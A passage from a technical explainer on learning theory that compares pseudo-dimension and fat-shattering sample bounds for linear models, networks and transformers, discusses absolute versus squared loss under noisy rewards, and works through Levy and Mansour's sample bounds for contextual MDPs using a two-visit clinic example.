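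Anthony and Bartlett give a version with constants. For ℓ layers, n inputs between −1 and 1, and activation functions with values in [−1,1] and slopes of at most 1, it is

fat(γ) ≤ 4 (32/γ)^(2ℓ) (2V)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) ln(2n + 2)

For the small network, with V = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10¹⁹. The weight-counting bound is smaller until the hidden layers are wide enough to give the network close to 10¹⁸ weights.

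Most of this number comes from the proof, which builds a cover for each layer out of a much finer cover for the layer before. The random signs from the linear case give a far smaller bound. If the class shatters N inputs, the expected value of the largest Σ sᵢf(xᵢ) over all f is at least Nγ. For the 20 measurements and the constant term, the corresponding largest sum is at most √(2N ln 42) on average. A unit multiplies it by at most V, since a weighted sum cannot exceed V times its largest term. Clipping does not increase it, by an inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand. After three layers,

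Nγ ≤ V³ √(2N ln 42), so fat(γ) ≤ 2V⁶ ln 42/γ² ≈ 7.5 V⁶/γ² for V ≥ 1

At V = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is about 750 instead of 7 × 10¹⁹, and much less than 193,000. But V = 1 is a severe restriction for a unit with 64 inputs. If its incoming weights average 0.1 in absolute value, V is 6.4 and the bound rises to 51 million. The bound reaches 193,000 at V ≈ 2.5.

Neither kind of bound gives a useful guarantee for networks of today's size. For a network with 10 billion weights and 40 layers, an error of 0.1 would require about a trillion patients, more than have ever lived, even if the pseudo-dimension were only as large as the number of weights. The norm bound contains V⁸⁰, which is over 10⁶⁴ for V = 6.4. A better proof can't improve the weight-counting bound much, because when all weight settings are allowed, some distributions require nearly as many examples as the upper bound. A useful guarantee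 would also have to use other information, such as properties of the data or of the weights that training reaches.

### Transformers

Learned reward models are often transformers, the networks behind language models, with a single number as output. A transformer reads a sequence of T symbols, and its attention layers let each position collect information from the others. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies hard attention, a simplified form in which each position reads only from the positions with the highest score. The VC dimension of these transformers is at most of order L W log(TW), and some examples reach order L W log(TW/L).

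Their upper bound extends the counting argument for ordinary networks. Once we fix the outcome of each score comparison, the output is again a polynomial in the weights. Subtracting a threshold from that polynomial changes neither the number of polynomials nor their degree, so the same upper bound holds for the pseudo-dimension of the real-valued output. The lower bound uses the input sequence as a lookup table. One weight can point to any of T positions, so it can encode about log₂ T labels.

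Sequence length therefore matters little. With 10 billion weights, going from a thousand to a million symbols raises log(TW) by about 23%. But the dependence on W and L is as bad as for ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues also review norm-based bounds for transformers and find the same tradeoff, with one bound that does not depend on sequence length but grows exponentially with depth.

Practical transformers use softmax attention, which weights all positions with exponential functions, so the output is no longer piecewise polynomial. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer of fixed size grows at most like n⁴ in the input length n. The exponent is 4 because the transformer computes roughly n² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the bound grows with the square of their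 number. The paper's lower bound is of order n and relies on position codes that change with the function to be computed, so the true growth rate could be anywhere between n and n⁴.

Other recent work uses the pseudo-dimension mainly because it requires no limit on the weights. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) shows that the pseudo-dimension is finite for any fixed architecture, and uses this instead of covering numbers that are available only for bounded weights. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) bounds it by counting arithmetic operations, the method that Bartlett and Tewari use for policies. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) bounds it for transformers in which most weights are zero and the positions of the others are fixed.

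### The classes side by side

The last column of the table gives (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, without constant factors, where d is the smaller of Pdim(F) and fat(ε/4). If we knew both dimensions exactly, fat(ε/4) would never be larger than Pdim(F). For networks we know only upper bounds, and the bound on Pdim(F) from counting weights can be the smaller one. In the second and third rows and the two network rows, outputs lie between −1 and 1.

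| Class | Pdim | fat(γ) | Smaller bound at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 features, any weights | 20 | 20 | 2,300 (both) |
| Linear, 1,000,000 features, RB = 1 | 1,000,000 | 1/γ², at most 1,000,000 | 160,000 (fat-shattering) |
| Linear, 1,000,000 features in [−1,1], absolute weights sum to at most 1 | 1,000,000 | at most 29/γ² | 4.6 million (fat-shattering) |
| Total variation at most 1 on an interval | infinite | 1 + 1/(2γ), rounded down | 2,400 (fat-shattering) |
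| 1-Lipschitz on a 2-dimensional cube | infinite | (1 + 1/(2γ))², fraction rounded down | 44,000 (fat-shattering) |
| 1-Lipschitz on a 5-dimensional cube | infinite | (1 + 1/(2γ))⁵, fraction rounded down | 410 million (fat-shattering) |
| Network with 5,569 weights, V = 1 | at most 193,000 | at most 7.5/γ² | 1.2 million (fat-shattering) |
| The same network, V = 6.4 | at most 193,000 | at most 514,000/γ² | 19 million (pseudo-dimension) |

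## How does noise in the rewards change what absolute loss can learn?

The sample sizes derived so far bring the risk E|f(x) − y|, the average distance from the observed scores, close to the lowest risk in F. But to choose a treatment, the clinic needs E|f(x) − r(x)| to be small, where r(x) is the expected score. If outcomes are noisy, the function in F with the lowest risk can be far from r, even if F contains r.

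### The median minimises absolute loss

Suppose a treatment leads to a score of 1 with probability 0.3 and a score of 0 otherwise. A prediction v between 0 and 1 is off by 1 − v in the first case and by v in the second, so its expected absolute loss is

0.3(1 − v) + 0.7v = 0.3 + 0.4v

Predicting 0 gives an expected absolute loss of 0.30, while predicting the true mean of 0.3 gives 0.42. If F contains both predictions, more data only makes ERM more likely to pick 0.

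Raising the prediction v slightly moves it away from the outcomes below it and towards those above it. The slope of the expected loss is therefore P(y < v) − P(y > v), which is negative below the median and positive above it. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for any quantile and expresses the excess loss as the integral of this slope from the quantile to the prediction. In the example the slope is 0.4 between 0 and 1, so the true mean has an excess loss of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

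Ayoub and colleagues show that a small E|f(x) − r(x)| limits the reward lost, but they warn against minimising absolute loss to achieve it, because with noisy rewards this fits the median reward rather than the mean. Suppose one treatment cures 45% of patients (score 1) and does nothing for the rest (score 0), while another always scores 0.1. The median scores are 0 and 0.1, so a clinic that chooses by median picks the second treatment and loses 0.35 per patient on average.

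Absolute loss causes the same problem for transition probabilities. To learn them by regression, Levy and Mansour turn each observed transition into one example per possible next state, with label 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. If four next states are equally likely, each label is 1 with probability 1/4. The expected absolute loss per example is then 0.25 for predicting 0 and 0.375 for predicting the true probability. ERM therefore predicts 0 for all four states, and these predictions cannot be rescaled to sum to 1.

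If one next state has a probability above 1/2, ERM predicts 1 for it and 0 for the rest. In the two-visit clinic, the drug gave a severe patient a 70% chance of a mild record. The learned model would raise that chance to 100%, which would raise Q(severe, drug) from 0.98 to 1.1.

### When the two guarantees agree

A small risk, unlike a small excess risk, guarantees that f is close on average to the mean outcome r. At each x, the distance from f(x) to the average outcome is at most the average distance from f(x) to the outcomes, so E|f(x) − r(x)| ≤ E|f(x) − y|. But by the triangle inequality, a risk of ε also implies E|y − r(x)| ≤ 2ε, so the risk can be small only when the outcomes are nearly noise-free. In the example above, no prediction has a risk below 0.30.

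The two guarantees coincide if rewards are deterministic. They also have the same target if F contains r and the noise has equal mean and median, as symmetric measurement errors do. Levy and Mansour's planning argument assumes that E|f(x) − r(x)| is small, but ERM fits only observed rewards, so with absolute loss the argument needs a condition like these.

Even when the median is the right target, a small excess loss does not always mean that the prediction is close to the median. If outcomes 0 and 1 are equally likely, every prediction between 0 and 1 has an expected absolute loss of 1/2. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2011) bounds the distance from the median by a constant times the excess loss raised to the power 1/q, where q depends on how much probability lies near the median. If the outcomes have a density bounded away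 from zero there, q = 2. For example, if outcomes are spread evenly within 0.2 of r(x), a prediction that is off by t ≤ 0.2 has an excess loss of t²/0.4, so an error of 0.05 raises the loss by about 0.006.

If a positive share of the outcomes falls exactly on the median, q can be 1. Suppose 80% of the recorded scores are correct and the rest are typing errors of any kind. The expected loss rises with a slope of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on either side of the correct score, so a prediction with excess loss ε is within ε/0.6 of that score. The mean of the recorded scores could be off by as much as 0.2, so the median is the better target here.

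### Squared loss recovers the mean

For squared loss, the risk splits into two parts:

E(f(x) − y)² = E(f(x) − r(x))² + E(r(x) − y)²

The cross term vanishes because the outcomes at each x average to r(x). The second part does not depend on f, so r has the lowest risk of all functions. The table gives the expected losses for the outcome that is 1 with probability 0.3. It also includes log loss, −y ln v − (1 − y) ln(1 − v), which Ayoub and colleagues show is also minimized at the mean.

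| Prediction v | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 (the mean) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Levy and Mansour (2026) use least squares in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* because it suits estimating an expectation from noisy examples. Their setting corresponds to a clinic that sees each patient once.

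Log loss has an advantage when the best policy nearly always succeeds. Let v* be the expected reward of the best policy, A the number of actions, and n the number of patients, and suppose the data contain the reward of every action for each patient. For a finite class F that contains r, Ayoub and colleagues bound the reward lost after fitting with log loss by a constant times

√( (1 − v*) A ln(|F|/δ)/n ) + A ln(|F|/δ)/n

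When v* is close to 1, the first term almost disappears and the loss shrinks like 1/n. Fitting with squared loss may not achieve this rate. For every n, Ayoub and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs and two candidate functions in which 1 − v* is below 1/n, but the function fitted with squared loss has a mean absolute error of at least 1/(3√n) with probability at least 18%.

### How many examples squared loss needs

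If F contains r, the excess squared risk of f is E(f(x) − r(x))². The mean absolute error is at most the square root of this, so an excess squared risk of ε² guarantees a mean absolute error of at most ε. Uniform convergence takes on the order of d/t² examples to reach an excess risk of t, and setting t = ε² gives d/ε⁴. This is why Levy and Mansour's bounds for contextual MDPs with known, context-independent transitions grow like 1/ε⁴ for squared loss but like 1/ε² for absolute loss.

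The 1/ε⁴ is too pessimistic for many classes. Uniform convergence controls the full average loss of each function, including the noise in the outcomes. ERM only compares functions on the same patients, and most of the noise cancels when the functions are close to each other. For one patient, the difference between the losses of f and r is

Z = (f(x) − y)² − (r(x) − y)² = (f(x) − r(x)) (f(x) + r(x) − 2y)

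The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so E Z² ≤ 4 E(f(x) − r(x))² = 4 E Z. The variance of Z is therefore at most four times its mean, and Z fluctuates less as f gets closer to r.

Bernstein's inequality is like Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. It shows that a function with excess risk s has an average loss on m examples as low as that of r with probability at most exp(−3ms/28). For a class of M functions, the union bound with s = ε² then gives

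m ≥ (28/3) ln(M/δ)/ε²

For 1,000 functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,200 examples. The uniform convergence bound for the same absolute error is about 212,000.

For an infinite class of dimension d, the corresponding sample size is d/ε² up to logarithms. For linear functions with d features, *Excess Risk Bounds for Exponentially Concave Losses* (2014) proves, under an extra assumption, an excess risk of order d ln n/n for a family of losses that includes squared loss. Setting this equal to ε² gives the same sample size.

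The argument also works when F does not contain r, as long as F is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. Let g be the best function in F. Moving from g a small step towards another function f in F cannot lower the risk, which implies

E(f(x) − g(x))² ≤ excess risk of f

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses this inequality to get fast rates. The bound on the variance of Z then holds with g in place of r. With d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, f is within ε of g, so f is at most ε farther from r than g is. Linear functions, functions of bounded variation and Lipschitz functions form convex classes, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not.

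If F is not convex, the fast rate can fail. Suppose F contains only the constants 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + t or 1/2 − t. The squared risks of the two constants differ by 2t, and telling which is smaller takes on the order of 1/t² examples. A prediction of 0.5, which is not in F, has about half the risk of either. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, report that methods that can return functions outside F achieve fast rates under weaker conditions but must be more complicated than ERM.

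The fast rate also depends on how quickly fat(γ) grows as γ shrinks. For linear functions with bounded weights and any number of features, *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* states that an excess risk of order 1/√n is unavoidable, even with squared loss. Reaching an absolute error of ε then takes 1/ε⁴ examples, the same as d/ε² with d replaced by fat(ε) = 1/ε².

Absolute loss can also have a fast rate. Steinwart and Christmann prove a similar variance bound for it, which is strongest when the density of the outcomes near the median stays above the same positive constant for every x. The learned function then approaches the median as fast as a function learned with squared loss approaches the mean.

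### Rewards without noise

If a fixed rule computes the score from the record and the treatment, then y = r(x), and the two kinds of absolute error are equal. If F also contains r, fewer examples are enough. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, give the known bound

m = O( (1/ε) (fat(cε) ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) )

for a constant c. This has 1/ε where the bound for noisy outcomes has 1/ε². For a dimension of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 560 examples instead of 5,600, ignoring constants.

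A finite fat-shattering dimension is therefore sufficient, but it is not necessary. Suppose records come in infinitely many types 0, 1, 2, …, and each function f assigns a digit bⱼ of 0 or 1 to every type j, with only finitely many ones. Its value at type j is

f(j) = (3/4) bⱼ + (1/8)(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …)

The second term encodes the whole list of digits and is always below 1/4, so values are at least 3/4 where the digit is 1 and below 1/4 where it is 0. With all thresholds at 1/2, the class shatters every finite set of types at a margin of 1/4, so fat(1/4) is infinite. But a single noise-free score identifies the function. For example, if a patient of type 7 scores 0.15625, then b₇ = 0 and the sum in brackets is 8 × 0.15625 = 1.25, or 1.01 in binary, so the digits are 1 for types 0 and 2 and 0 for all others.

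This example adapts one that Attias and colleagues take from Bartlett, Long and Williamson. It depends on reading the score to unlimited precision. With Gaussian noise, each further digit requires about four times as many patients, so no sample size is enough for all the functions. Bartlett, Long and Williamson prove in *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* that, for suitably regular noise, a class is learnable exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale.

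Averaging a function's values over records also destroys the code. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) studies functions that take a probability distribution over records and return the original function's expected value. For a class like the one above, these new functions are not learnable even from noise-free labels, because differences in the averaged digits can cancel differences in the code.

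### Dimensions for noise-free learning

Since fat(γ) does not decide which classes are learnable without noise, Attias and colleagues propose three other dimensions and compare them with one that Simon introduced in 1997. The graph, DS and Natarajan dimensions each count the largest set of inputs that meets a condition:

| Dimension at scale γ | Condition on the inputs | Meaning of a finite dimension at every scale |
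|---|---|---|
| Graph | Each input has one fixed value. For every subset, F contains a function that equals the fixed values outside the subset and differs by more than γ on it. | Every ERM method learns the class, and the converse holds. |
| DS (Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz) | F contains a finite set of functions in which each one has, for every input, a partner that differs from it only there, and by more than γ. | Necessary for learning; conjectured to be sufficient. |
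| Natarajan (Simon) | Each input has two fixed values at least 2γ apart, and F contains functions that take them in every combination. | Necessary for learning; conjectured not to be sufficient. |

With two or more inputs, all three conditions require different functions to agree exactly. In the class with the code, no two functions agree on any input, so all three dimensions are at most 1.

The fourth measure, the one-inclusion graph (OIG) dimension, is finite at every scale exactly when some method learns the class. Suppose a learner knows the scores of all but one of n patients and must predict the last. Several functions in F may fit the known scores but disagree about the missing one, and a prediction rule must pick one value for each such group of functions. The rule fails on an input if its prediction is off by more than γ when that input's score is the missing one. The OIG dimension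 at scale γ is the largest n for which some n inputs, and some finite set of functions on them, make every rule fail on more than a third of the inputs for at least one function.

If the dimension is finite, there are rules whose predictions are off by more than γ with probability at most 1/3. Attias and colleagues make the error small by training such a predictor repeatedly on reweighted data and taking a weighted median of the results. According to *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024), the smallest possible sample size is almost proportional to the OIG dimension at a suitable scale, but Attias and colleagues note that this dimension can be hard to calculate.

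The graph dimension can be infinite when the OIG dimension is finite. Suppose a treatment works only for an unknown finite set of record types. The score is 1/2 plus a small code that identifies the set for types in the set, and 0 for all others. If every score in the sample is 0, an ERM method may return a function that predicts success for thousands of unseen types, because that function fits the sample perfectly. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a positive score needs only about ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or 30 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. By then, with probability at least 1 − δ, either it has seen the code or success is rare enough that predicting 0 has small error. A class can therefore be learnable even if some ERM methods fail to learn it, whereas with noisy outcomes and no assumption about F, every ERM method can learn any learnable class.

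Attias and colleagues also study noise-free prediction one input at a time, where an adversary picks the inputs. They consider binary trees in which each node is an input and its two branches are two possible values for that input. For every path through the tree, F must contain a function that fits it. A tree's score is the smallest total gap between branch values along any path, and the online dimension is the largest score of any tree. The lowest total loss that a learner can guarantee, over any number of rounds, is between half the online dimension and the full dimension.

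## How does a bound for learning rewards become a bound on the quality of a policy?

The bounds so far limit the average error of a predicted reward. A policy's value is the sum of its rewards over several visits, and the policy picks treatments by comparing predictions, so small prediction errors can still lead to bad choices. Levy and Mansour turn a supervised bound for rewards into a bound on the value a clinic loses by following the learned policy.

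### One decision process per patient

In the two-visit clinic, a patient's condition can change from severe to mild, but the patient's medical history up to the first visit stays the same. Levy and Mansour call such fixed information the context. All contexts in a contextual MDP share the same states S, actions A and horizon H, but each context c has its own expected rewards r^c(s, a) and possibly its own transition probabilities P^c. Each episode is one patient's course of treatment. The patient's context is drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution, and the learner sees it before choosing a policy. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced the model in 2015, but in their version the learner cannot see the context.

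Keeping the context separate from the state leaves a small MDP that a computer can solve exactly for any given patient. If the context were part of the state, almost every patient would have their own states, and a table would be useless. The difficult part is regression. Each pair of a state and an action has its own class of reward functions, so 10 states and 2 treatments give 20 regression problems. Let d be the largest dimension among these classes.

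The states come in layers, one for each step, so a patient never visits the same state twice. We can make any other MDP layered by copying each state for each step, which multiplies |S| by up to H.

### Why the supervised bounds apply

The sample bounds require independent examples, and successive visits by one patient aren't independent. Levy and Mansour therefore take at most one example from each episode.

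The simplest case is when the transition probabilities are known and the same for all patients. Suppose the clinic wants to learn how well the drug works for severe patients at the second visit, and it treats everyone by the same policy at the first visit. Whether a patient is then severe depends on chance and not on their context, so the patients who reach the severe state are a random sample of all patients. Each of them gets the drug and contributes one pair (c, r). These pairs are independent draws from one distribution.

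If older patients were more likely to become severe, the sample would contain too many of them, and the fitted function could be inaccurate for younger patients. This is why context-dependent transitions are harder.

### The algorithm for known transitions

1. For each state s, find the policy that reaches s with the highest probability, p_s. This is an ordinary planning problem in which s has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0.
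2. If p_s is below ε/(6|S|), skip s and predict a reward of 0 there.
3. Otherwise, choose an accuracy ε_s for the rewards in s. It is ε/(6p_s|S||A|) if p_s is at most 1/|S|, and ε/(6H|S||A|) if p_s is larger.
4. For each action a, run the policy from step 1, take action a on reaching s, and record the context and the reward. Repeat this for (2/p_s)(m + ln(4|S||A|/δ)) episodes, where m is the number of examples that the supervised bound requires for accuracy ε_s and failure probability δ/(4|S||A|).
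5. Run ERM on the examples for each pair (s, a) to get a function f_{s,a}.
6. When a new patient arrives with context c, use the predictions f_{s,a}(c) as rewards in the known MDP and compute its best policy.

On average, a fraction p_s of the episodes reaches s, so the expected number of examples from step 4 is more than 2m. By Chernoff's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but works well for rare events, step 4 then yields at least m examples with probability at least 1 − δ/(4|S||A|).

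Suppose |S| = 10, |A| = 2, H = 5 and ε = 0.1. The total reward over five steps can reach 5, so ε is 2% of the range. The algorithm skips states that every policy reaches with probability below 1/600. The last column of the table shows how the number of episodes per action varies, leaving out the dimension, logarithms and constants.

| Highest probability of reaching s | Accuracy ε_s | 1/(p_s ε_s²) |
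|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | skipped | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.42 | 2,880 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 14,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 144,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00017 | 72 million |

An error in a rarely reached state has little effect on the policy's quality, because few patients get there. The clinic can therefore accept a rough estimate for that state, which takes fewer examples and so makes up for the many episodes needed to collect each one. If the algorithm required an accuracy of 0.00017 in every state, the entry for the state with p_s = 0.002 would be 18 billion instead of 2,880.

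### How reward errors add up

Fix a context c and a policy π_c, and let q(s) be the probability that this policy reaches s. The value of the policy is

V = Σ_s q(s) Σ_a π_c(a|s) r^c(s, a)

The learned model has the same transitions and therefore the same q(s). Its value V̂ differs from V only through the rewards:

|V − V̂| ≤ Σ_s q(s) Σ_a π_c(a|s) |r^c(s, a) − f_{s,a}(c)|

If the policy were the same for all patients, the weights q(s)π(a|s) would add up to 1 in each layer, and an average error of ε/(2H) for every state-action pair would keep the total error below ε/2. But the policy depends on the context, and planning favours treatments whose predicted rewards are too high. The policy may therefore give a treatment mainly to the patients for whom the prediction is most wrong, and the average error over all patients doesn't limit the error for this group.

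The proof therefore replaces q(s) by its largest possible value, p_s, and π_c(a|s) by 1 for every pair (s, a) that the algorithm samples. After averaging over contexts, each such pair contributes at most p_s times its average error. Because these contributions add up, the required accuracy depends on the number of states and actions.

Suppose that each class contains the true reward function, so that the average error for a sampled pair is at most ε_s. (With noisy rewards, absolute loss guarantees this only if the mean and the median agree.) The error then has three parts:

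- The policy reaches each skipped state with probability less than ε/(6|S|), and the error there is at most 1. All skipped states together contribute at most ε/6.
- If p_s is between ε/(6|S|) and 1/|S|, then p_s × ε_s = ε/(6|S||A|). There are at most |S||A| such pairs, so they contribute at most ε/6.
- If p_s is above 1/|S|, then p_s × ε_s is at most ε/(6H|S||A|), and these pairs contribute at most ε/(6H).

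The sum is at most ε/2 for every policy, including policies that depend on the context. The rest of the argument works as it did for ERM. Let π* be the best policy for the true rewards and π̂ the best policy for the learned ones. On average over contexts,

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε/2 ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/2 ≤ V(π̂) + ε

so the learned policy loses at most ε.

In a layered MDP, the factor H in the accuracy is unnecessary. If ε_s = ε/(6p_s|S||A|) for every state that the algorithm samples, the sampled pairs together contribute at most ε/6. In the example, a state with p_s = 0.5 would then need an accuracy of 0.0017 instead of 0.00017, and one hundredth as many episodes.

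### When no function in the class fits

For each state-action pair, the best function in the class has some average error, and the approximation error α is the largest of these errors. By Levy and Mansour's theorem, the value of the learned policy is at most ε + 2αH below that of the best policy. The 2αH term arises because each of the H steps adds an error of up to α to the estimated value of the best policy, and again to that of the learned policy.

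This is correct if the best function is within α of the true reward for every context. But α is an average over contexts, so a policy can again single out the patients for whom the error is large. The proof subtracts α from each error and then replaces q(s)π_c(a|s) with p_s. This replacement is valid only for nonnegative terms, and some terms can be negative after the subtraction.

A counterexample needs only one visit (H = 1) and ten treatments. One treatment always scores 0.5, and its function class contains the correct function. The other nine always score 0, but each of their classes contains a single function, which wrongly predicts a score of 1 for 5% of patients. These nine groups of patients don't overlap, so the learned policy gives a useless treatment to 45% of patients. It loses 0.5 for each of them, or 0.225 on average over all patients. Since α = 0.05, ε + 2αH is 0.1 + ε, which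 is less than the loss whenever ε < 0.125.

The argument for α = 0 also bounds the loss when α is positive. Each sampled pair adds at most p_s × α, so the loss is at most ε + 2α|A| Σ p_s, which can be as large as ε + 2α|S||A|. The bound agrees with the theorem when α = 0.

### Counting episodes

The most expensive states are those with p_s above 1/|S|. For each action, they require about |S|/ε_s² episodes times the dimension and a logarithm, where 1/ε_s² = 36H²|S|²|A|²/ε². Since there are at most |S||A| pairs, the textbook pseudo-dimension bound gives

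O( H²|S|⁴|A|³ (Pdim ln(H|S||A|/ε) + ln(|S||A|/δ)) / ε² )

episodes, plus a smaller term of order |S|²|A| ln(|S||A|/δ)/ε. The textbook bound for the fat-shattering dimension gives the same expression with Fdim ln²(H|S||A|/ε) in place of Pdim ln(H|S||A|/ε), where Fdim is the largest value of fat(ε_s/256) over all states and actions.

Levy and Mansour's corollary for the fat-shattering dimension has the factor |S|²|A|, but its proof ends with |S|⁴|A|³. This text uses the larger powers because they match the pseudo-dimension bound and the paper's summary table. They make the bound in the example 400 times larger.

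With the simpler accuracy ε/(6p_s|S||A|), the same calculation gives |S|³|A|³ instead of H²|S|⁴|A|³. In the example, this is 250 times smaller for a fixed d.

### Unknown or context-dependent transitions

The table gives Levy and Mansour's bounds on the number of episodes in four settings, omitting logarithmic factors. For squared loss, they require an average squared error of ε_s², so those bounds have higher powers of 1/ε.

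| Transitions | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known, same for all contexts | d H²\|S\|⁴\|A\|³/ε² | d H⁴\|S\|⁶\|A\|⁵/ε⁴ |
| Unknown, same for all contexts | d H⁵\|S\|⁵\|A\|³/ε³ | d H⁴\|S\|⁶\|A\|⁵/ε⁴ |
| Known, context-dependent | d H⁵\|S\|⁵\|A\|³/ε⁶ | d H⁷\|S\|⁵\|A\|³/ε⁸ |
| Unknown, context-dependent | d H⁹\|S\|¹¹\|A\|²/ε⁶ | d H¹³\|S\|¹⁵\|A\|²/ε⁸ |

If the transitions are unknown but the same for everyone, the algorithm learns them one layer at a time by counting how often each next state occurs. It uses the layers it has already learned to reach the next one. In the learned model, state-action pairs that it can't sample often enough lead to an artificial end state with reward 0.

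The entry for absolute loss combines two episode counts. Learning the rewards takes about dH²|S|⁴|A|³/ε² episodes, as before, and learning the transitions takes about H⁵|S|⁵|A|/ε³. The dimension d affects only the first. In the example, the estimated next-state probabilities for each pair may be off by at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ in total, which takes about 490 billion visits to each pair. The estimates must be this accurate mainly because transition errors must stay well below the threshold for skipping a state. Otherwise the algorithm might treat an unreachable state as reachable.

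If the transitions depend on the context but are known, the learner can correct the bias in its sample. For each patient, it computes the probability that its policy reaches s. If this probability is at least some threshold, it keeps the example with a probability equal to the threshold divided by the probability of reaching s, so every such patient has the same chance of entering the sample. It ignores patients below the threshold and skips a state if too few patients remain.

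With unknown, context-dependent transitions, the learner can't compute these probabilities. It fits one reward function and one transition function per layer, with the state and action as additional inputs. This reduces the number of ERM runs from |S||A| to H, but the transition class must contain the true transition probabilities. Under absolute loss, regression on 0/1 labels estimates the median rather than the transition probability, so the absolute-loss bound needs nearly deterministic transitions.

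The proof requires the estimated transition probabilities to be accurate for almost all contexts, states and actions, not just on average. By Markov's inequality, an average error of order ε² is enough to ensure this, which takes about 1/ε⁴ examples. The remaining factor of 1/ε² in the sample bound comes from two thresholds, one for how likely a patient is to reach the state and one for the share of patients who are at least that likely to reach it.

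Levy and Mansour note that two standard lower bounds apply to all four settings, one of order d ln(1/δ)/ε² and one of order |S||A| ln(|S|/δ)/ε². They leave open whether contextual MDPs need more samples than these bounds require.

### What the symbol d hides

The table has the same d for both dimensions. The pseudo-dimension doesn't depend on ε, |S|, |A| or H, but the fat-shattering dimension does, because its scale shrinks with the required accuracy. For the states that are easiest to reach, the scale is

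ε_s/256 = ε/(1536 H|S||A|)

In the example this is 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. Linear rewards with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1 have fat(γ) = 1/γ² if the number of features is unlimited, so d is about 2.4 × 10¹². Written out, d = (1536 H|S||A|/ε)², and the order of the bound changes from dH²|S|⁴|A|³/ε² to

H⁴|S|⁶|A|⁵/ε⁴

Doubling the number of states now multiplies the bound by 64 instead of 16. In general, if fat(γ) grows like γ⁻ᵖ, each of the four exponents increases by p.

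At this scale, a limit on the weights lowers the fat-shattering dimension only if there are more than 2.4 trillion features. With fewer, the two dimensions are equal, and the pseudo-dimension gives the better bound because the logarithm in that bound is not squared.

Taking the largest dimension over all states adds to the problem. A state with p_s = 0.01 has a scale of 0.083/256 and a dimension of about 9.4 million, but Levy and Mansour's bound uses 2.4 × 10¹² for it too.

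### What sharper bounds change

Alon and colleagues' sharp bound replaces fat(ε_s/256) with fat(ε_s/4) and removes the squared logarithm. For the linear rewards, the larger scale lowers the dimension by a factor of 64² = 4,096, to 576 million. The learning method of Aiyer and colleagues can use a scale almost as large as ε_s, where the dimension is still 36 million. Neither result changes the exponents, because the scale is still proportional to ε/(H|S||A|).

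A bound that uses all scales does change them. In *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies*, Rudelson and Vershynin removed the extra logarithm from the chaining integral over the fat-shattering dimension. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) uses their theorem to derive a sample size of order

(1/ε²) ( (∫ √fat(γ) dγ)² + ln(1/δ) ), with γ running upwards from a constant times ε

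For the linear rewards, √fat(γ) is 1/γ, so the integral is about ln(1/ε_s). In the example, its square is about 76, which replaces a dimension of 2.4 × 10¹². The bound is again of order H²|S|⁴|A|³/ε², up to logarithms.

The next table shows each bound applied to the example with δ = 0.05, leaving out constant factors. The dimension term includes the logarithms that multiply the dimension.

| Bound for each reward class | Dimension term | Episodes |
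|---|---|---|
| Fat-shattering, textbook | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Fat-shattering, sharp single scale | 5.8 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fat-shattering, all scales | 76 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Pseudo-dimension, 20 features | 138 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Pseudo-dimension, 1,000,000 features | 6.9 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

All of these numbers are larger than the world's population. For 20 features, using the simpler accuracy ε/(6p_s|S||A|) lowers the bound from 29 billion to about 90 million.

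If noise makes the mean and the median differ, the clinic should use squared loss instead. With D features and a class that contains the true reward function, this again takes on the order of DH²|S|⁴|A|³/ε² episodes, up to logarithms. If the number of features is unlimited and only the weights are bounded, the lower bound from the previous section implies that ERM needs about 1/ε_s⁴ examples for some distributions. In that case H⁴|S|⁶|A|⁵/ε⁴ is the correct order for this algorithm, and a better analysis of the regression step can't reduce it.

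### Grouping similar patients

Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, take a different approach. They assume that patients with similar contexts have similar rewards and transitions, with known limits on how fast these change. Their algorithm covers the space of contexts with N small balls and treats all patients in a ball as if they had the same MDP. Within each ball it explores by assuming the highest possible reward for any state that it has not yet visited often enough. The number of episodes in which it loses more than ε is at most of order

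N H²|S||A| (|S| + ln(N|S||A|/δ) ln(N/δ)) / ε³

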